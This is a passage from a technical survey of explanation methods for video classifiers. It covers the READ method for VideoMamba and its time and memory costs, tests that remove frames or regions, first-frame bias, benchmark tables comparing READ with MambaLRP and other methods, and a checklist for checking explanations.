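where $m^{(\ell)}$ is everything the block adds to the vector. This is the idea behind Integrated Gradients, applied to a single vector inside the model, so it requires no further runs of the network.

READ corrects for the short convolution before the scan, which mixes each token with the three tokens that precede it in scan order. Part of the score at each position therefore belongs to those three tokens. READ divides the score among all four according to the size of the filter's weights, without crossing into another frame. In one VideoMamba model, this moves credit by 1.16 patches on average.

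**Combine the blocks.** READ adds up a token's scores from all blocks, using only the 96 channels with the largest weights in each. It then reduces the total where contributions cancel, multiplying it by the square of

$$\frac{|\text{sum of contributions}|}{\text{sum of their absolute values}}$$

If a patch has contributions of 3 and −1, the sum is 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the final score is 0.5. A patch with a single contribution of 2 keeps its score of 2.

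READ computes frame scores by averaging over the patches. It also partly corrects for position, because the first frame comes just before the class token in the backward scan, so its contribution decays least.

### What is exact and what is approximate

With the coefficients fixed, the unrolled terms add up exactly to the state. The averaged gradients also account exactly for how much each whole block changes the class score.

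READ only approximates how one token's contribution in one block affects the final class score, because it assumes that later blocks leave the contribution unchanged. In reality, those blocks respond to it, and their gates may change as a result. READ uses each gate's value but gives no credit to the tokens that helped set it. The gate-swapping experiment suggests that this omission could be important.

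Mixing in earlier blocks is another source of error. By the time a middle block reads a patch's position, earlier scans have added information from other patches. READ assigns relevance to the position where the block read the information, whereas MambaLRP traces it further back. The weighting for cancellation then changes the scores by design, so the finished map does not add up to the class score.

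### Time and memory

The table shows the time and memory needed to produce one explanation for the largest VideoMamba model on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. The figures exclude classification itself, which takes 37 milliseconds and 0.51 GB. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM.

| Method | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 194 ms | 5.67 GB |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 2,017 ms | 5.47 GB |
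| MambaLRP, released code | 19,807 ms | 6.08 GB |
| MambaLRP, optimised | 143 ms | 7.01 GB |
| READ | 125 ms | 3.47 GB |
| READ, streaming | 172 ms | 0.06 GB |

The streaming version of READ takes each block in turn, adds its scores to the map and discards its values. It produces exactly the same map as ordinary READ. MambaLRP cannot work this way because the relevance entering a block depends on all the blocks above it. Lee and Millan Arias' DynamicLRP, which runs on Mamba without Mamba-specific rules, also works backwards from stored values.

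READ's advantage is therefore its lower memory use. Its streaming version is slightly slower than optimised MambaLRP but needs less than a hundredth of the extra memory. The gap widens with depth, as MambaLRP's extra memory rises from 1.74 GB for the smallest VideoMamba model to 7.01 GB for the largest, while streaming READ's stays at about 0.06 GB. For both methods, memory also grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so doubling the frames roughly doubles it.

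The two MambaLRP rows compare implementations that apply the same rules and produce practically identical maps, but the optimised one is almost 140 times faster. The released code processes tokens one at a time in a Python loop, while the optimised version uses a fast routine for the whole scan. LRP is therefore fast enough for video when implemented efficiently. When the GPU has enough memory, MambaLRP is more thorough because it follows relevance through every block. Streaming READ can explain long clips and large models that would otherwise not fit in memory.

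## Testing explanations of video classifiers

The usual test for text explanations also works for video. A tester removes the parts that the explanation ranks highest and records how the prediction changes. But removing part of a video can add motion or flashes that were not in the original. Suppose a ball moves two pixels per frame. If the tester paints one frame grey, the clip contains a flash. If the tester cuts the frame out, the ball jumps four pixels and seems to double its speed for a moment. If the tester replaces the frame with a copy of the previous one, the ball stops and then jumps. A network that detects change may react to any of these effects, whether or not its original prediction depended on the missing frame.

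Removing small patches makes a video flicker, because a patch can disappear in one frame and return in the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* that the flicker can make a random map look better than Grad-CAM. Deleting randomly scattered patches lowered the predicted probability more than deleting the regions Grad-CAM had marked. In their example, though, the randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise.

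### Frames that can replace each other

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so removing one often doesn't change the class score. Suppose frames A and B both show a racket hitting a ball, and either one is enough for the network to reach a score of 1. Leave-one-out gives both frames zero relevance, because the score stays at 1 when either is removed.

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, avoid this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players. It averages how much the class score $f$ changes when frame $i$ joins each possible selection $S$ of the other frames:

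$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the full set of frames, and the weights make every order of adding them equally likely. Frame A adds 1 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after, so each frame receives 0.5.

This requires a class score for clips of any length. Price and Damen avoid filling the gaps with duplicated frames, because networks can respond strangely to such clips. Instead, they extract features from each frame, train small networks to classify selections of one to eight frames, and average the results. Sampling the selections reduced the number of evaluations for a 49-frame video from about $10^{14}$ to 49,000.

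They tested the method on TRN, a network that compares features from different frames, using eight frames per video from Something-Something. Discarding the four lowest-ranked frames raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% for Grad-CAM and 7% for Integrated Gradients. Ranking the frames required knowing the true class, so this gain is not achievable in practice. The test also suits the Shapley value, which is calculated by leaving out frames.

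### Choosing how to remove something

Each way of removing part of a video answers a different question.

| Removal | What a lower class score suggests | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | The network needed something visible there | Hard edges and flashes |
| Blur | It needed the fine detail | Large shapes and movements remain |
| Filling in from the surroundings | It needed this content and not just something similar | The filling may restore the evidence |
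| Repeating a neighbouring frame | It needed the change at that moment | Movement stops, then jumps |
| Dropping the frame | It needed this frame in addition to the others | The action seems faster |

Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (*REVEX*, 2024) chose to hide regions of the video with blur after finding that black patches disrupted predictions wherever they were placed. They also softened the edges of each patch so that it would not add a new shape. Blur is a sensible default for testing regions, but a weak test of whether a classifier relies on movement, because the movement of a rising arm is still visible when the arm is blurred.

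In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, the extended version of their work on masks that follow moving objects, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) fill the masked regions instead of leaving them blank. They draw replacement pixels from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding patches, and average the predictions. Their faster version treats the network as linear near the original clip, so the average is the same as filling each hole with the local mean. Filling changed the maps but did not consistently improve them. On one network, the insertion score improved from 0.548 to 0.576, while the deletion score worsened from 0.244 to 0.258.

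Repeating frames tests the role of movement more directly. *Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) searched for the stretch of a clip where freezing the picture lowered the class score most, and tried playing that stretch backwards. On KTH, a dataset of simple human actions, reversal had little effect because one cycle of the action looks much the same in both directions. An unchanged score after reversal therefore does not show that a network ignores movement.

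Models that accept sequences of different lengths can be tested by dropping parts of the input. *READ* compares masking with pruning, which passes only the remaining tokens to VideoMamba. On Kinetics, weakening READ's penalty for contributions that cancel each other improved its region scores under masking but worsened them under pruning. Testing with only one removal method may therefore lead to settings that suit that method instead of the model.

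### How far the measures agree

Li and colleagues propose a way to measure the reliability of a test. They score several explanation methods on many videos and check whether the methods come out in the same order each time:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{p<q}w_pw_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q}w_pw_q}$$

Here $\rho_{pq}$ is the rank correlation between the orderings of the methods on videos $p$ and $q$, and $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on video $p$. Insertion was much more reliable than deletion by this standard. Deleting irregular segments that follow the picture's contents was slightly more reliable than deleting square patches.

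A consistent test can still be wrong. If a test scored maps only on smoothness, it would put the methods in the same order on every video and rank them all above random noise. Insertion favours smooth maps to some extent, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because restoring a connected region helps the network sooner than restoring scattered pixels.

Deletion and insertion scores can rank two methods in opposite order. Uchiyama and colleagues compared four established methods and two versions of their own method on a 3D network called R(2+1)D. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a clip and marks isolated pixels, had the best deletion score (0.056) and the worst insertion score (0.275). Grad-CAM, which marks large areas, had the worst deletion score (0.245) but the second-best insertion score (0.674).

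When explanation methods are compared on more measures, more of them come out best on at least one. Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six removal-based methods to video, and the table shows three of them on TimeSformer. Average drop is how much the prediction falls when regions are perturbed, with more relevant regions perturbed less. Pointing is how often the highest point of the relevance map lies inside a box around the person.

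| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.195 | 0.812 | 11.2% | 23.3% |
| Video RISE | 0.228 | 0.754 | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Video LOCO | 0.328 | 0.718 | 61.4% | 43.3% |

Video RISE's result may be due to the measure, because a map that marks nearly everything as relevant leaves the clip almost intact, so the prediction hardly falls. The pointing results come from only 30 videos, so the difference between 23.3% and 43.3% is six videos.

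The results also seem to depend on which methods are compared and which settings are used. The table shows insertion scores from three studies, each of which introduced a new method or adapted existing ones. AOSA uses masks that follow moving objects, and STEP searches for a smooth mask.

| Study | Network | Its own method | Grad-CAM | Earlier video method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | R(2+1)D | STEP: 0.80 | 0.74 | none |
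| Uchiyama and colleagues | R(2+1)D | AOSA: 0.69 | 0.67 | STEP: 0.61 |
| Gaya-Morey and colleagues | TPN | Video LIME: 0.76 | 0.69 | AOSA: 0.58 |

STEP beat Grad-CAM in the first study but lost to it in the second, and AOSA beat Grad-CAM in the second but lost to it in the third. The studies used different clips, versions of networks and ways of removing pixels, so the results could all be right. But Gaya-Morey and colleagues used the same blur to create their maps and to test them, which gives their methods an advantage over Grad-CAM. A method's lead in the paper that introduces it is therefore weak evidence that it will lead in other studies.

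Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each video and trained new networks on what remained. STEP gave the highest accuracy, especially when they kept 5% or 10% of the pixels. But this test measures what a new network can learn from those pixels, not what the original network used. The shape of the kept region may also reveal the class.

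### Frames, regions and both together

A map of a video makes claims about when the evidence appeared and where, which need separate tests:

- **Frames.** Add up or average the relevance in each frame, then remove or restore whole frames.
- **Regions.** Rank the patches within each frame, and remove or restore the same share of patches in every frame.
- **Both together.** Rank every patch in every frame on a single list.

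A method can do well at one level and badly at another. Suppose a clip has two frames, each with one patch showing a hand and one showing a wall, and the class score is the sum of the four patches' contributions.

| | Hand, frame 1 | Wall, frame 1 | Hand, frame 2 | Wall, frame 2 | Total per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 and 4 |
| Method X | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 and 7 |
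| Method Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 and 3 |

Method X ranks the hand above the wall in both frames but picks the wrong frame, while method Y picks the right frame but ranks the wall above the hand. If a tester restores the two highest-ranked patches on a single list, X recovers both hands and 9 of the 10 points, and Y recovers 6 points. X therefore scores better on regions and on regions and frames combined, but Y scores better on frames alone.

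A bias toward one moment in the video has a similar effect. Adding the same amount of relevance to every patch in the first frame can change the order of the frames, but not the order of patches within a frame.

### The VideoMamba comparison

*READ* compares four methods at all three levels on VideoMamba. The researchers who developed READ ran the test themselves. They used Something-Something, Kinetics-400 and COIN, a collection of instructional videos covering 180 tasks, such as opening a champagne bottle. They removed or restored one sixteenth of the clip at a time, with the mean colour in place of missing pixels, and calculated

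$$\text{gap}=\text{area under the insertion curve}-\text{area under the deletion curve}$$

A larger gap is better. The comparison included two content-free controls, a random map and a map centred on the middle of the picture. These are the results for the small version of VideoMamba:

| Level | Dataset | Centred | Random | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
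| Frames | Something-Something | −0.010 | −0.025 | 0.095 | 0.081 | **0.184** | 0.154 |
| Frames | Kinetics | −0.010 | −0.024 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.139 | **0.144** |
| Frames | COIN | −0.003 | −0.018 | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.253 | **0.298** |
| Regions | Something-Something | 0.101 | −0.031 | 0.281 | 0.205 | **0.451** | 0.364 |
| Regions | Kinetics | 0.053 | −0.029 | 0.241 | 0.236 | **0.536** | 0.433 |
| Regions | COIN | 0.009 | −0.032 | 0.209 | 0.250 | **0.564** | 0.467 |
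| Both | Something-Something | 0.100 | −0.031 | 0.302 | 0.217 | **0.474** | 0.390 |
| Both | Kinetics | 0.053 | −0.029 | 0.258 | 0.245 | **0.547** | 0.452 |
| Both | COIN | 0.006 | −0.032 | 0.243 | 0.265 | **0.610** | 0.547 |

MambaLRP performed best on regions, and on regions and frames combined, for all three datasets. It also performed best on frames alone for Something-Something. It beat READ on regions by about 0.09 to 0.10, possibly because it traces relevance back through every block.

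READ led on frames for Kinetics and COIN, but by only 0.005 on Kinetics. These leads also depend on model size, since READ beat MambaLRP on both datasets with the small and medium versions of VideoMamba but trailed it with the tiny one. MambaLRP led in the combined test with every model and dataset.

The researchers also averaged the methods' ranks over 54 combinations of dataset, model size, level and removal method. A statistical test found no significant difference between MambaLRP and READ. However, the combinations are not independent, because many use the same clips, and averaging hides MambaLRP's clear lead on regions. The results by level are more useful for choosing a method.

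The researchers examined two of READ's settings with the same kind of test and on two of the same datasets as the comparison, but ran MambaLRP's rules unchanged, which may have helped READ a little. However, they kept one READ configuration throughout, even though others scored higher on individual tests. On Something-Something, for example, READ without its post-processing reached 0.174 on frames, which would have closed two thirds of the gap to MambaLRP. They also reported many results that favour MambaLRP, which makes the comparison more credible.

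The centred control scored 0.101 on regions for Something-Something, about half as much as Integrated Gradients, without using the model or the clip. Objects in these videos are often near the middle of the picture, so a comparison with random maps alone would have made Integrated Gradients look better than it is.

### First-frame bias

*READ* also counts how often frame 0, the first in the clip, has the highest relevance. The table gives the results for the small model, with 300 clips per dataset.

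| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 6.2% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 6.7% |
| Kinetics | 6.2% | 86.7% | 14.7% | 67.0% | 28.0% |
| COIN | 3.1% | 71.7% | 9.0% | 12.7% | 3.7% |

The three other methods chose frame 0 more often than chance with every model and dataset. READ did so only on Kinetics, where it chose frame 0 between 12.3% and 28.0% of the time, depending on the model.

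The likely cause is that VideoMamba's backward scan processes frame 0 last. The researchers tested this on 40 clips of pure noise, in which no frame is more informative than another. With the Something-Something model, the correlation between a frame's relevance and its position was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so relevance tended to fall from the start of the clip to the end. The correlation was 0.07 for READ and 0.04 for random maps. With the Kinetics model, it was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

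This does not show that MambaLRP is wrong. If the scan makes VideoMamba depend more on frame 0, even when the input is noise, a faithful explanation should assign that frame more relevance. READ partly corrects for position, so its lower figures are partly a result of its design. The frame tests do not show whether MambaLRP is wrong either. On Kinetics, MambaLRP chose frame 0 more than twice as often as READ but scored almost the same, and Integrated Gradients chose it least often but scored only 0.074.

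A more direct test would be to mask each frame in turn, average the drop in the class score over many clips, and check whether masking frame 0 causes the largest drop. Repeating the count on an untrained VideoMamba would show how much of the preference for frame 0 comes from the scan order alone.

A frame's position can also matter for good reasons. Price and Damen found that late frames were the most important for "plugging something into something", because they distinguish it from plugging something in and pulling it right out again. For TRN, middle frames had more relevance than end frames on average, the reverse of the border effect that Anders and colleagues found in C3D. Uneven average relevance across frames is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is faulty.

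### Annotated time spans

COIN's annotations mark when each step of a task begins and ends. *READ* uses 300 clips to check whether the most relevant frame falls inside an annotated step, and to measure the share of positive relevance that falls inside annotated steps. Each cell gives the results for the tiny, small and medium models.

| Method | Highest frame inside a step | Relevance inside a step |
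|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3%, 44.3%, 52.0% | 50.1%, 50.0%, 50.0% |
| Layer-CAM | 37.0%, 17.7%, 20.3% | 45.4%, 34.4%, 37.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.0%, 46.0%, 48.7% | 50.0%, 50.2%, 50.0% |
| MambaLRP | 50.3%, 47.3%, 47.0% | 56.5%, 55.0%, 55.7% |
| READ | 59.3%, 53.3%, 58.3% | 60.6%, 59.5%, 59.7% |

READ did best on both measures. For the highest frame, Integrated Gradients and MambaLRP did no better than random, and Layer-CAM did much worse. Random maps do not depend on the model, yet their results vary from 44.3% to 52.0%, so this measure is noisy with 300 clips. Chance is about 50%, so READ's 53.3% with the small model is little evidence that it beats chance. The share of relevance varies less, and on that measure MambaLRP is also above chance.

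Layer-CAM's poor result probably comes from its bias towards the first frame. The centred control, which scored only 7.3%, gives every frame the same relevance, so the program has to break a tie. If it does so by picking frame 0, the low score suggests that frame 0 is rarely part of a step. With the small model, Layer-CAM chose frame 0 in 71.7% of COIN clips. If it did no better than chance in the other clips, it would score about 19%, close to its actual 17.7%.

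A perfect score would not prove that an explanation is faithful. VideoMamba classifies the whole task, and it might recognise "open a champagne bottle" from frames that show a bottle standing on a table before anyone touches it. An explanation that marked those frames would be faithful but would lose points.

### Object boxes, optical flow and human judgement

Boxes have the same limitation in space. Several methods tested by Gaya-Morey and colleagues marked the wicket in a clip of cricket bowling, which lies outside the box around the bowler. Li and colleagues found that a network recognised basketball partly by the backboard. Both explanations would count as misses against a box around the person, though they may describe the networks accurately. Gaya-Morey and colleagues therefore recommend using boxes to compare networks rather than explanation methods. That makes sense if a developer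 wants a network to rely on the person and already trusts the explanation.

A box test also needs a centred control. *READ* reports that on Something-Something, the highest point of the centred map lay inside a box around a hand or object in 70% of frames, the same as for Integrated Gradients and more than Layer-CAM's 66%. MambaLRP scored higher than READ on this measure, 90% compared with 81%, but READ placed 86% of its positive relevance inside the boxes, compared with 81% for MambaLRP.

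Optical flow shows where something moves, whether or not the network used that movement. In the test by Hiley and colleagues, 47.5% of the positions that guided backpropagation marked as relevant contained movement. This was the largest share of any method tested, although the researchers suspected that guided backpropagation represented the network poorly. They could not measure how much of the relevant movement a map had missed, because optical flow also includes camera movement. Without that measure, a map that marks a single moving pixel gets a perfect score, and so does a copy of the optical flow. The copy is a useful control because it contains no information about the network.

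These tests have hardly used human judgement. Li and colleagues call their box test subjective because people drew the boxes, but nobody rated the maps. Uchiyama and colleagues describe their explanations as easy for users to understand but did not test this on users. Asking people which map looks best would measure plausibility. A better study would show people the maps and ask them to predict how the network will classify an altered clip, such as one with the ball removed or the movement frozen. The researchers could then compare these predictions with those of people who had seen only the original video.

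### A short checking procedure

1. **Choose the question.** Use blur or mean colour to ask what the network needed to see, and repeated frames to ask which changes it needed. Repeat the test with a second way of removing things.
2. **Damage clips at random.** If removing a random 10% of a clip ruins most predictions, the network is reacting to the damage. Switch to larger regions, softer edges or a different filling.
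3. **Add controls.** Include random maps and a centred map. For a claim about movement, add a map of the optical flow. For a claim about time, add rankings that always start with the first, middle or last frame.
4. **Test all three levels.** Report frames, regions and both together, with separate insertion and deletion scores. Explain the predicted class, so that the true label cannot leak into the ranking.
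5. **Explain an untrained copy.** Average the frame relevance over a few hundred clips for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. If both favour the same frames, the architecture or the explanation method is the likely cause. If only the trained network does, shift the clip by several frames to see whether the relevance follows the content or stays in the same position.
6. **Change the class.** Explain a class unrelated to the video as well as the runner-up. Similar maps for the runner-up may reflect shared evidence, but an unrelated class should produce a different map.
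7. **Alter the video.** Use boxes and time spans to find clips where the explanation disagrees with the annotation, then change the disputed part. If the map marks the wicket, remove it and keep the bowler, then do the reverse, and compare the class scores.
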